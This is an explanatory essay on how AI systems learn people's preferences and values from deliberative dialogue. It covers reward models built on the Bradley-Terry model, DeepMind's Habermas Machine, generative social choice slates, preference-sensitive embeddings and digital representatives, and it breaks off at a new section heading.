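# Learning preferences from deliberative dialogue, and the problem of representing what people value

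## Preferences, values and the records that deliberation leaves

Learning preferences from deliberative dialogue means using the record of a discussion to model what its participants want. The record may be a transcript, an exchange of written opinions or an interview. Researchers may use the model to try to predict how each participant would vote, to draft a statement that a divided group can accept or, in more ambitious proposals, to let software speak for a person who is absent when a decision is made. All of these uses require inferring what people prefer or value from what they said. That inference can fail because people change their minds and because what they say in a given setting can be a poor guide to what they care about.

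A woman in a small online group discussing an annual tax on large fortunes says that the tax would be fair but would drive the rich abroad. What should a model record about her? It could record a vote, though it is unclear which way. It could record her worry about emigration, which is a belief about consequences and could be mistaken. It could record that she values fairness, which she would presumably bring to other questions too. Or perhaps it should record nothing yet, because she has named two considerations without weighing one against the other.

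She is invented, but both halves of her remark are common opinions in the United States. Nearly three-quarters of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *What people think about taxing wealth* (2026) agreed that raising wealth taxes on billionaires would be fair. In Napolitan News Service's *49% Think Raising Taxes on the Wealthy Helps the Economy* (2025), 81% of voters thought that wealthy residents would probably leave a state that raised its income taxes significantly. The two polls covered different taxes and different samples, so they don't show how many people hold both opinions. A survey of 3,062 Americans by Stanford's Rock Center for Corporate Governance (2019) comes closer to measuring that, because it found that a majority favoured a wealth tax, but not if it harmed the economy.

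### Four terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Preferences* (2006), treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation. If the speaker would rather have a wealth tax than a higher income tax, that is a preference, but her remark names no alternative. The choice of alternative can matter a great deal. NatCen's *Funding the UK's Future Investments* describes a citizens' jury of 39 people who spent ten hours on tax and spending. The jurors found it hard to agree which wealth tax was fairer, and only a small majority preferred a tax on millionaires to alternatives such as inheritance tax.

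The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses a stricter notion, on which a preference in economics is a judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes both that economists use the word this way and that they should, and argues that economics doesn't need the kind of explicit definition Hausman wants. Whoever is right about economics, the strict notion makes it easy to see that the speaker has given two considerations that would go into her overall judgement, but not the judgement itself.

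Decision theorists usually assume that such a total exists. This assumption, called completeness, is that for any two options a person either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways in which it can fail, and any of them could apply to the speaker. She may have a ranking that she would discover with a little more thought. She may be able to settle the matter in more than one way, with nothing about her now that determines which. Or she may be unable to compare fairness with economic loss, however long she thinks. Software that has to output a number will output one in all three cases, and the number won't show which case applies.

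An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a single thing. If the speaker rates her support for the wealth tax at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, she is reporting an attitude. Much of what opinion surveys collect is attitudes. Her rating does not determine her preferences, because she could rate the wealth tax and a higher income tax both at 7 and still clearly prefer one.

A value is a standard that a person uses to judge options across many situations. Singh (2026), in *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's phrase for this, "a trans-situational goal". Fairness is one of the speaker's values if she would also appeal to it when discussing inheritance or university fees, which a single remark about one tax cannot establish.

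AI research has often conflated preferences and values. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers on training language models with human feedback. They found "preference" used to mean usefulness, taste in style or principles of behaviour, and "value" used to mean anything from socially acceptable conduct to decisions unlikely to do harm. They point out that the difference matters in practice, because a user may mind a system that goes against her values more than one that misjudges her tastes.

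Deliberation is discussion aimed at informed opinions, in which participants are willing to revise their views. The wording follows a definition by the political theorist Simone Chambers, which Singh quotes, and it does not require participants to end in agreement. The NatCen jury is an example, since its members heard from tax specialists, questioned the options among themselves and then made decisions. A family argument about tax usually is not, because nobody involved is willing to change their mind. This requirement makes it awkward to learn preferences from deliberation, because participants must be open to changing the preferences that the researcher wants to measure.

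### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most attempts to teach AI systems what people want start from people's choices between answers, which contain much less information than a discussion. In the usual procedure, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, developers have a language model write several answers to the same request and pay people to say which is better. They then train a reward model, a second model that gives each text a score, so that the answers people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce text that scores well. Raters mostly see two answers at a time, and most studies give them no way to say that neither is any good.

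The usual link between choices and scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from an online textbook on the method, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. If r_a and r_b are the scores of texts a and b, the probability that a person picks a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

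With equal scores, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. A score difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A score on its own therefore does not mean that a text is good.

Training uses the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the algorithm computes the probability that the current scores assign to what the person picked, and takes its negative logarithm as a penalty. The penalty is 0.31 for a choice to which the model gave a probability of 73%, and 1.31 for one to which it gave 27%. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. The model is useful because it computes scores from the wording of a text, so it can also score texts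 that nobody has compared.

The formula does not distinguish disagreement within a group from indecision in one person. Suppose 100 people compare "introduce a wealth tax" with "leave taxes as they are", and 73 choose the tax. The best-fitting score difference is about 1. It is also about 1 if one person answers the same question 100 times and chooses the tax 73 times, although the group may consist entirely of people with firm opinions and the single person is clearly undecided.

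Suppose someone prefers a wealth tax to an income tax rise, an income tax rise to spending cuts, and spending cuts to a wealth tax, because each comparison draws their attention to a different consideration. No set of scores for the three options can reproduce these preferences. Given one comparison of each pair, the best fit assigns all three options the same score, so the model predicts indifference even though the person had a preference in every pair. RLHF Book lists such cycles among the known problems with preference data, along with preferences that drift during labelling and answers that depend on how the question is framed.

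A bare comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. Suppose the speaker, made to choose, clicks "leave taxes as they are", and a man in her group does the same because he thinks any tax on wealth is theft. The reward model receives two identical data points. If the government then proposes a charge on the assets of people who emigrate, her objection may disappear, while his will probably grow. Nobody could predict this difference from the two clicks, but one sentence from each person explaining their choice might be enough.

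A British study shows the same gap with real respondents. Rowlingson, Sood and Tu (2021), in *Public attitudes to a wealth tax*, surveyed 2,243 people and then held four focus groups. One survey question described a person with a house worth £2 million and an income of £30,000, who could not pay the tax out of income. Letting such a person pay less was the most popular of four remedies, with 42% in support. Focus group participants thought it unfair to count the main home as taxable wealth and wanted the exemption to make up for that, a reason the survey percentage does not show. Some of the 42% might therefore drop the exemption if the tax excluded main homes.

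### Five kinds of record

A dialogue record is the stored text of a discussion, interview or written exchange, with any ratings or survey answers attached. Researchers use five main kinds, which differ in how much of the speaker's position they preserve.

Most group transcripts with surveys before and after come from deliberative polls, in which small groups discuss balanced briefing material. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) uses one from 2021 in which 617 Americans met online in 116 groups. Its agenda included a wealth tax of 2% above $50 million and 3% above $1 billion. Participants spoke in turns of up to 45 seconds, and before and after the event they rated each proposal from 0 to 10 or ticked "no opinion". The transcript can help explain the ratings. Support for a regional minimum wage fell from 81.6% to 61.6% at this event, and Stanford News' *Stanford students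 put deliberative democracy into action* (2021) reports that participants were concerned that businesses would relocate to places with lower wages, much as the speaker worried that millionaires would leave.

Transcripts have gaps, though. On a typical agenda item, 28% of a group's members said nothing, so the record holds only their ratings. What people did say is hard to classify. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to label 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal, supporting it, or neutral, unclear or mixed. "Fair, but it would drive the rich abroad" would probably get the last label, as would remarks from people with no opinion to express. When four graduate students labelled a sample of 40 statements by hand, all four agreed on only 15. The model agreed with the students' consensus at least as well as an individual student did, which supports using it on a large scale, but the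 labels are still a matter of judgement. The researchers then averaged over whole groups, which suits a study of how groups shift but is little help to someone who wants to represent one speaker.

Finding values in a transcript seems to be no easier. Singh had two people mark the values, clashes between values and points of agreement in five House of Commons debates. Together they found 52 items, but only 18 were on both lists. This was a small student project, but both coders worked from the same written instructions.

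Rounds of written opinion and critique give a more even record, because everyone has to write. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure for the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for drafting group statements. Each participant first writes a short opinion with reasons. Participants then rank several candidate statements for the group, criticise the winner, rank the revised versions and choose between the old winner and the new one. The sequence takes about 15 minutes per question. The record therefore holds both prose and rankings from each person on the same subject, and researchers can use these pairs to train a model that predicts whether someone who wrote a given opinion would agree with a given statement. But participants respond only to the drafts and never to one another, so if the speaker wrote that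 a draft ignores emigration, nobody would ask her how sure she is.

Records of choices with written reasons are shorter still. A person picks one of two or more options and adds a few lines explaining why. Kirk and colleagues found a few studies that collected feedback on a model's output as comments in ordinary language. Such a record ties each reason to a definite choice, which a transcript seldom does. The speaker would have to choose one side and then explain her choice. But she would write the reason after choosing, and may give one only because the form asks for it.

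An interview reveals the most about a single person's thinking, because the interviewer can follow up. The speaker's reply to "Would you still object if every country had the same tax?" would be good evidence of whether she objects mainly because of her worry or her sense of fairness. People can also introduce their own options. In the survey by Rowlingson and colleagues, respondents chose one threshold and one rate, but in the focus groups, which are interviews with several people at once, some participants spontaneously proposed a series of thresholds with rising rates. The drawback is that much of what the record contains depends on the interviewer's questions.

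The last kind is ordinary chat, such as conversations with a chatbot or threads on a forum like Reddit. These chats are not deliberative, because participants need not be seeking an informed opinion or be willing to revise one, but researchers use them in the same way. Kirk and colleagues describe studies that inferred approval from language patterns or signs of emotion in a conversation, and others that took data from social media, whose users became raters without knowing it. Chats are plentiful, but they rarely come with a survey answer that researchers could use to check an inference. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best arguments against a wealth tax may oppose the tax, or may be preparing to debate it with someone else.

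### Four views and four questions

Researchers who use these records have different ideas of what they contain. On one view, what people write is evidence of preferences they already hold, and the speaker's remark is a noisy sign of how she would vote. On a second, a model represents her if it leads to the same outcome as her own participation would have, whether or not it has her reasons right. On a third, people form their preferences while they talk, so there may be nothing to record about her until the group has finished. On a fourth, the reasons people give show the values that a model should represent, so "fair" is the most important word in her remark.

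These views differ on four questions. Do people have stable preferences, or would they answer differently next month for no particular reason? Does what people say show what they value, or mainly what sounds acceptable to others? Is the view someone holds after discussion truer than the one they held before? Can a model built from someone's words answer for them on a question they never discussed?

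## First view: what people write is evidence of preferences they already hold

On this view, the woman who called a wealth tax fair but feared that it would drive the rich abroad already has a preference about the tax, even though she did not state it. Her words are evidence of that preference, because people who write as she does probably vote differently from people who write that any tax on wealth is theft. A model can learn such tendencies from enough people who have both written an opinion and rated some proposals. Researchers can then test the model on ratings they held back.

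The view's great strength is that it can be tested. Researchers can check whether the model correctly predicted that she would give a statement 5 out of 7 without settling what preferences are or which of her two reasons matters more to her. The view requires only that her preference exists when she writes and lasts until she rates the statement, which in most of the experiments is less than an hour later. The preference doesn't have to be permanent, or even clear to her.

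Good predictions would also be useful because people only have time to compare a handful of proposals, while a model can score thousands of drafts for every member of a group and pick one that all of them might accept.

### Predicting one person's agreement

Reward models usually score a text as if everyone wanted the same thing. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at DeepMind to train a model for groups whose members disagree. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and sorted them into 746 small groups. They wrote 152 public policy questions by hand, had a language model produce 3,500 more in the same style, and kept 2,922 after filtering.

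In each round, participants first rated a one-sentence position on the question, so the researchers knew how divided the group was. Each participant then wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used these opinions to write several candidate consensus statements, each meant to win the agreement of as many participants as possible. Participants rated the candidates for agreement and for quality, each on a seven-point scale.

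These ratings trained an agreement model, which predicts how far a given person would agree with a given text. Its input is the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and its output is a score. Every participant rated six statements, which makes up to 15 pairs for training. The training follows the Bradley-Terry method of ordinary reward models with one change, which is that the score depends on the person's opinion o as well as on the text:

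P(a over b, for a person with opinion o) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a, o) − r(b, o))))

Because this reward model takes a person's opinion as an input, it can score the same text high for a supporter and low for an opponent. If people's opinions reveal which side they are on, the model can distinguish a divided group from an undecided one, which an ordinary reward model cannot do.

In the finished system, a version of Chinchilla fine-tuned on highly rated statements writes 16 candidates, the agreement model scores each one for each member, and the group sees the candidate with the highest average score. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a prompted, unmodified Chinchilla in more than 70% of comparisons. They also agreed more with the system's statements than with those the fine-tuned model produced without the selection step, though by a smaller margin.

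Participants also rated the system's best statement above the best opinion from another group member 65% of the time. This comparison was fairly easy to win, since the members had written to express their own views and not to find a compromise. The group began divided in roughly half of the rounds. In 41% of those, at least one candidate statement won some degree of agreement from every member, which is a more impressive result.

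Bakker and colleagues tested whether people's written opinions are evidence of what they would accept. People might agree with a statement because it is sensible and well written, whatever the group had said, so the researchers left one or two members' opinions out of the input without telling anyone. The excluded members agreed with the resulting statements less than the included members did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, though both rated the statements' quality almost the same. The opinions therefore did carry information about what the people who wrote them would accept. But the difference is modest, and it reflects how well the drafting model used the opinions, not how accurately the agreement model predicts ratings.

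Caution is also warranted because Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice and dropped the ratings of those whose two answers differed too much. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) reports that this removed a third of the participants. Some of them may have been careless, as paid online respondents often are. Others may have had no settled preference, in which case Bakker and colleagues tested the view mostly on the people it fits best.

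### From predicted scores to a group's choice

An agreement model predicts what individuals will accept. To choose one statement for a group, the system also needs a rule for combining the predictions, and different rules can choose different statements. Suppose that statement A proposes a wealth tax, B proposes one that takes effect only if neighbouring countries adopt it too, and C proposes leaving taxes alone. Three people have these predicted levels of agreement:

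| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Second person | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Third person | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Mean | 5.00 | 4.67 | 3.33 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The highest mean belongs to A and the highest minimum to B. Bakker and colleagues used a family of rules from welfare economics that has both as extreme cases. If u_i is the predicted agreement of person i and n is the number of people, the group's score is

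W_α = [(1/n) Σ u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how strongly the rule favours equality. At α = 0 the formula is the ordinary mean, which economists call utilitarian. As α grows, low scores weigh more heavily, until only the unhappiest person's score counts. This extreme is called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare. (At α = 1 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it, giving A 3.66 and B 4.64.) In this example the winner changes from A to B when α passes about 0.3. What the three people wrote doesn't show whether α should be above or below that, so whoever sets α also decides whether the third person's objection can block A.

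The successor to this system, the Habermas Machine, converts the scores into rankings and counts them as votes. It uses the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs. Here A beats both B and C by two votes to one. An option that beats every other always wins under this method, so A wins.

Sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose that among nine people A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method scores each chain of victories by the smallest winning vote in it. The chain from A through B to C scores 6, while C's direct victory over A scores only 5, so A ranks above C despite losing to it head to head. A also ranks above B, by 7 to 5, and wins. Adding near-copies of a statement does not split its vote, which makes the method suitable for machine-written candidates.

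Tessler and colleagues explained in January 2026 why rankings may be preferable to scores. Averaging scores assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, which is questionable, and it rewards exaggeration. If the third person overstated their liking for B and the model predicted 6 instead of 4, B would win with the highest mean. Their ranking would still be C, B, A, and the Schulze method would still choose A. But rankings don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. The third person's last place for A counts the same whether they find A acceptable or intolerable.

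In practice the choice of rule may matter less than the example suggests. Bakker and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the product of scores in a separate experiment and found no reliable difference in how much the average member, or the most dissatisfied one, agreed with the winning statement. They point out that their system already raised the lowest rating in the group when it maximised the mean. The 16 candidates may rarely have included a pair like A and B, where one greatly pleases most members and the other is tolerable to all. The rules could produce different results with a more varied set of candidates.

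### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) is the larger of the two studies, with 5,734 participants in the UK. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Participants usually worked in groups of five and discussed three questions in about an hour. They had five minutes to write each opinion, and the opinions averaged 65 words.

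Before participants see any statement, the system holds a simulated election. A language model writes many candidate statements, the agreement model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the Schulze method picks a winner. Participants then rank the winners of several such elections, and the Schulze method combines their rankings. To produce revised statements, the system repeats the simulated election with the critiques and the first winning statement as additional input.

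The agreement model therefore only produces a shortlist. This limits the damage from a wrong prediction, because people can vote against a bad statement, though a good statement that the model discards never reaches them. The shortlisting still seems worthwhile. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed its statements.

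To compare the system with people, the 2024 study formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training, and they earned a generous bonus whenever their group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

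This advantage is real but small, and the mediators were amateurs. Tessler and colleagues think the system's speed matters more, because it takes seconds while the mediators needed several minutes.

The critiques had a clearer effect. In three sets of groups totaling 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of final choices. Tessler and colleagues ruled out the possibility that people preferred the revision only because they had put work into it. In their test, 245 new participants all wrote critiques, then ranked some statements written with the critiques and others written without them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

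Participants' own positions also moved. The study measured a group's agreement as the gap between the share of members on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement stayed flat in 75 further groups whose members rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement, so reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce the change. The change also did not seem to require a machine, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

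The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They met for three weekly sessions in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert evidence that a real assembly would hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found some evidence of a consistent shift on five of the nine questions, but no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements had caused it.

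These shifts pose a difficulty for the view that people already hold the preferences a model is meant to learn. Its defenders can point out that participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds, and that the model only needs to predict how people rate statements during the session. But the study also asked participants which text best expressed their current view. In two-thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own written opinion, which the agreement model uses as its evidence.

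The Habermas Machine was built on Chinchilla, a model from 2022, so its results are best treated as historical. Tessler and colleagues compared it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only a prompt, and found some evidence that the Habermas Machine performed better, because it had learned from people's actual rankings. It is unclear whether it would also outperform the language models of 2026. Some of the same researchers have used the data to train digital representatives, which are models that act on behalf of a particular person in a decision process.

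Most of what Tessler and colleagues added in 2026 concerns how the predictions could be unfair. An agreement model that is accurate on average may still be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and their votes in the simulated election would then be partly noise. The paper suggests showing participants the model's predictions so they can correct them, and asking people a clarifying question when its prediction for them is uncertain. The speaker in the wealth-tax discussion would be an obvious person to ask.

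The paper also discusses likely problems with large groups. A statement that must satisfy thousands of people may be short and bland, and it would be hard to check whether it reflected what they wrote. One proposal is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find a common statement at each table, and then merge the statements in two further stages. Residents could inspect the result at every stage. A possible weakness is that if two people at every table shared a minority view, it could be left out of every table's statement, and the 200 people who held it would never be counted together.

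Participants in these experiments never spoke to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the 2024 study published on the blog of the computing magazine CACM, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation.

### Minorities and the single statement

If the system chooses statement A for the three people in the example, someone could publish A as the group's view, even though the third person rejects it almost completely. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that a consensus statement might be mistaken for a unanimous view or used to justify actions that the group never endorsed.

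The Habermas Machine addresses this with a critique round. People who dislike the first statement have the most to criticize, and the system revises the statement in response to their critiques. Tessler and colleagues measured the effect with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar numbers. They placed each opinion and each group statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree" and calculated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

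On this measure, dissenters had slightly more than their share of influence over the wording of the revised statements. The measure is rough, because a participant's place on the line correlated at 0.64 with the rating they had given beforehand, and so accounted for about 41% of the variation in ratings. Dissenters may also have lost supporters, since members' positions shifted towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

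Tessler and colleagues also question whether endorsement has to mean agreement. Someone may accept a statement because it describes the disagreement fairly, for example by reporting that most members favour the tax while some fear emigration. The objection about hidden minorities is then much weaker. But someone who rates such a statement 6 may or may not want the tax, so such ratings are poorer evidence of preferences than they appear.

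### Slates of several statements

The other answer is to publish several statements, each for a different part of the group. Fish and colleagues call their version generative social choice. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally starts from a fixed list of options. Here the options are all the statements anyone could write, so the method reaches them through two kinds of query to a language model.

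A discriminative query is a request to predict how a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query is a request for a new statement for a set of people, with a number r that sets how broadly it should appeal. The ideal answer is the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. In the earlier example, the answer for r = 2 is A, because its second-highest rating, 7, is higher than B's. The answer for r = 3 is B, because the third-highest of three ratings is the lowest, and B's lowest rating is higher than A's.

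Suppose the procedure must choose five statements for 100 people. It first requests the statement that maximises the 20th-highest rating, predicts everyone's rating of it, and assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, and so on.

If all the answers to the queries are correct, the result satisfies a condition that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Under this condition, whenever 20 people would all rate the same possible statement at 5 or more, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates at 5 or more. The same must hold for every other rating level.

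The proof starts from the moment when the procedure first assigns a statement to a member of this group of 20. All 20 are still available, so there is a statement that at least 20 of the remaining people would rate at 5 or more, and the query must find one at least that good. Everyone who receives it rates it at 5 or more, including that first member. The guarantee covers only one member, and the other 19 may rate their statements lower. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger condition and showed that sometimes no slate can meet it.

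Large populations are also a problem because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. With 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people, because a widely popular statement may look no better within a small group than one that appeals only to that group. Fish and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that opinions have some structure, for example that people who disagree about one aspect of a subject tend to disagree about related ones. A random sample is then enough, and its required size does not grow with the population.

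A later version of the paper tests the method on abortion, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In August 2024, 100 US residents answered open questions about abortion and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". The model predicted each rating from the person's answers and their other four ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 levels on average. When two ratings differed, its predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The result was almost as good when the ratings came from two people rating the same statement, so the model wasn't relying only on how popular each statement was.

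This is strong evidence that people's views on abortion can be predicted, but not that their prose alone is enough to predict them. The model also had four ratings by the same person, with explanations. Someone who rates one pro-choice statement highly will probably do the same with the next. Many people also have firm views on abortion, so predicting the speaker's mixed feelings about a wealth tax would be a harder test.

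Fish and colleagues then used the procedure to write five statements and showed them to 100 new people. Three of the statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers matched each statement to 20 people to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Because the matching used people's own ratings, this result shows that the slate covered the range of opinion well, but not that anyone could have predicted which statement each person would choose.

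The procedure itself was not responsible for most of this success either. When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The procedure's advantage was clearer on proportionality. A slate would violate that condition if at least 20 people rated the same statement from the other slate above some level and their own assigned statements below it. The largest such group had five people for the procedure's slate and nine for the slate from the simple request.

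A slate of five still leaves out small minorities, because a group of 12 in 100 is too small to claim a statement. In *Generative Social Choice*, a successor with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) address this by limiting the total number of words and letting the number of statements vary. In their example, nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everyone but would suggest an even split. Under their condition, the nine get nine-tenths of the words and the tenth person gets the rest.

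Their algorithm, PROSE, divides the slate's word limit equally among the participants. With 80 people and 160 words, each person's share is two words, so a statement of 20 words needs ten supporters. PROSE starts at the highest level of satisfaction and prompts the language model for short statements that as many people as possible would rate at that level, then for longer ones. Whenever a statement has enough supporters for its length, PROSE adds it to the slate and removes the required number of those supporters from consideration. When no more statements qualify, it lowers the level by one and continues.

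Boehmer and colleagues also drop the assumption that the language model's answers are correct. If every predicted rating is within β levels of the truth, and every generated statement satisfies people to within δ levels of what the query asked for, the guarantee weakens by at most 2β + δ levels. If the model misses some of the most popular statements, groups must also be somewhat larger to have a claim. With β = 1 and no other errors, a group with a claim can still be ignored, but only if some of its members fall short by two levels or less. This guarantee needs a limit on the largest error, but experiments such as the one on abortion report the average error, and an average of 0.93 levels can include some errors of three or four levels.

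The authors tested PROSE on three sets of patients' drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 6, its slates averaged between 3.39 and 3.87, and those of the four alternative methods between 2.54 and 3.28. The scores came from GPT-4o, not from the patients or residents, and the scoring prompt was different from and more elaborate than the one inside PROSE. Results from the two prompts correlated only weakly. The authors take this as a sign that the evaluation was independent, but it also means that at least one of the prompts was a poor measure of what people thought. For the reviews of an obesity drug, PROSE averaged 3.39 and a method that used no reviews averaged 3.15, a difference that could be due to chance.

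### Why similar wording is not agreement

Building a slate requires finding people who could share a statement. Asking a language model about every person and every draft takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compare embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. They measure how close two texts are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They then assume that the closer a statement is to what someone wrote, the more that person agrees with it.

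Standard embeddings, however, are trained on tasks such as finding texts on the same topic. "A wealth tax is fair, so we should introduce it" and "a wealth tax is unfair, so we should not introduce it" have the same topic and nearly the same words, but nobody would endorse both. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe measured how much this matters in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), using 11 datasets from online deliberations.

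They found that similarity does predict approval to some extent. Participants approved of the statements closest to their own text about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than of the most distant ones. But people who share a position often share a vocabulary too, so the figures could not show which of the two the embeddings were picking up. The comparison of two statements p and n with a person's own text a can be written as a sum:

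sim(a, p) − sim(a, n) = (difference due to position) + (difference due to wording)

When both terms favour the same statement, it makes no difference which one the embedding mostly reflects.

Blair and colleagues built 875 cases in which similarity of wording conflicts with similarity of position. In each case, a language model rewrote a participant's text twice, once with the same position in new words and once with the opposite position in almost the same words. For example, one participant had argued that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding gave the reversed version a similarity to the original of 0.87, and the faithful paraphrase only 0.82. Across all the cases, four standard embeddings rated the paraphrase as closer to the original between 6% and 48% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same four were right 58% to 65% of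 the time on participants' real votes, but much of that modest success probably came from wording that happened to correlate with opinion.

To fix this, they trained the embedding on such conflicts. They generated opinions on 2,000 issues, partly taken from the Habermas Machine's questions, and had a language model write the same two kinds of rewrite for each opinion. They then adjusted the embedding until it tended to place the paraphrase closer to the original opinion. The best version's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 80.0% on the constructed cases, but only from 65.2% to 68.6% on real votes, where it improved by 12 points on Brexit and fell by seven on a universal basic income.

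Votes on the topic itself helped more. For each topic, Blair and colleagues kept the standard embedding and used some participants' votes to learn which combinations of its numbers mattered for agreement. This raised accuracy on other participants' votes to 77.6%, and about 50 recorded preferences between pairs of statements were enough to overtake the specially trained embedding. What people write therefore contains information about their preferences, but a model needs some choices on the same topic to make good use of it. Blair and colleagues recommend such embeddings for forming discussion groups or finding missing viewpoints, but advise against basing binding decisions on them.

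## Second view: a model represents a person if it leads to the same outcome

Suppose the woman who worries that a wealth tax would drive the rich abroad misses the last round of her group's discussion, and a language model writes her contribution instead. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model has represented her if the group reaches the same result it would have reached with her taking part. The model need not copy her words or reasoning, so this test seems to avoid the awkward question of what is going on in her mind.

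### Same words, same next step or same payoff

Jarrett and colleagues describe a group decision as a series of situations. In their main example, the Habermas Machine is the mediator, and the situations are the question, the machine's draft statement and its revised statement. A mechanism is any procedure that takes a situation and what the members say in it and produces the next situation. A member's payoff is how much they like the final result.

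The strictest standard requires a representative to write each possible text with the same probability as the person would, in every situation. Jarrett and colleagues call such a representative a digital clone. They think the standard asks for too much, because a clone would have to copy the woman's spelling mistakes, which make no difference to the decision. They also think comparing words can miss something important, because real models are only approximate copies and a small error in one round can grow in the rounds that build on it.

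A second standard is that the model leads to the same next step as the person would. For any mechanism, and any way of scoring a situation and what people then say in it, the expected score one step ahead must be the same whether the person or the model is speaking. Jarrett and colleagues prove that if all mechanisms and all scores count, only a clone can meet this standard, even though it sounds less strict. This is because a score can depend on anything, including style. If a score gave a point for every spelling mistake, for example, a model that made fewer mistakes than the person would fail.

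The standard they adopt is the loosest of the three, requiring only the same expected payoffs at the end of the whole discussion. A model that matches the person at every step will also match at the end, but a model can match at the end without matching at every step. For example, a model might make every point the woman would make, but always in the same flat prose. If neither the mechanisms nor anyone's payoff depends on style, the discussion ends as well for everyone as if she had taken part herself, even though a score for style would have revealed the difference after one step.

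Jarrett and colleagues turn this into a measure that they call representativity:

R = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) with the person], E[Q(ω) with the model] )

Here ω is the final outcome, τ is a mechanism, Q assigns payoffs to outcomes, and E is the expected value. L measures how far apart the two sets of payoffs are, so a lower L means better representation, despite its name.

R is a worst-case measure because it takes the maximum. Suppose the woman would have voted for the tax and asked the group to mention emigration, but her representative only votes for the tax. If the group only counts votes, her payoff is 5 out of 7 either way. If a mediator writes members' objections into a statement, she might get 6 by taking part and 4 through her representative. Over these two mechanisms, R is 2, the larger of the two differences, even though the omission does no harm when the group only counts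 votes.

### Writing other people's critiques

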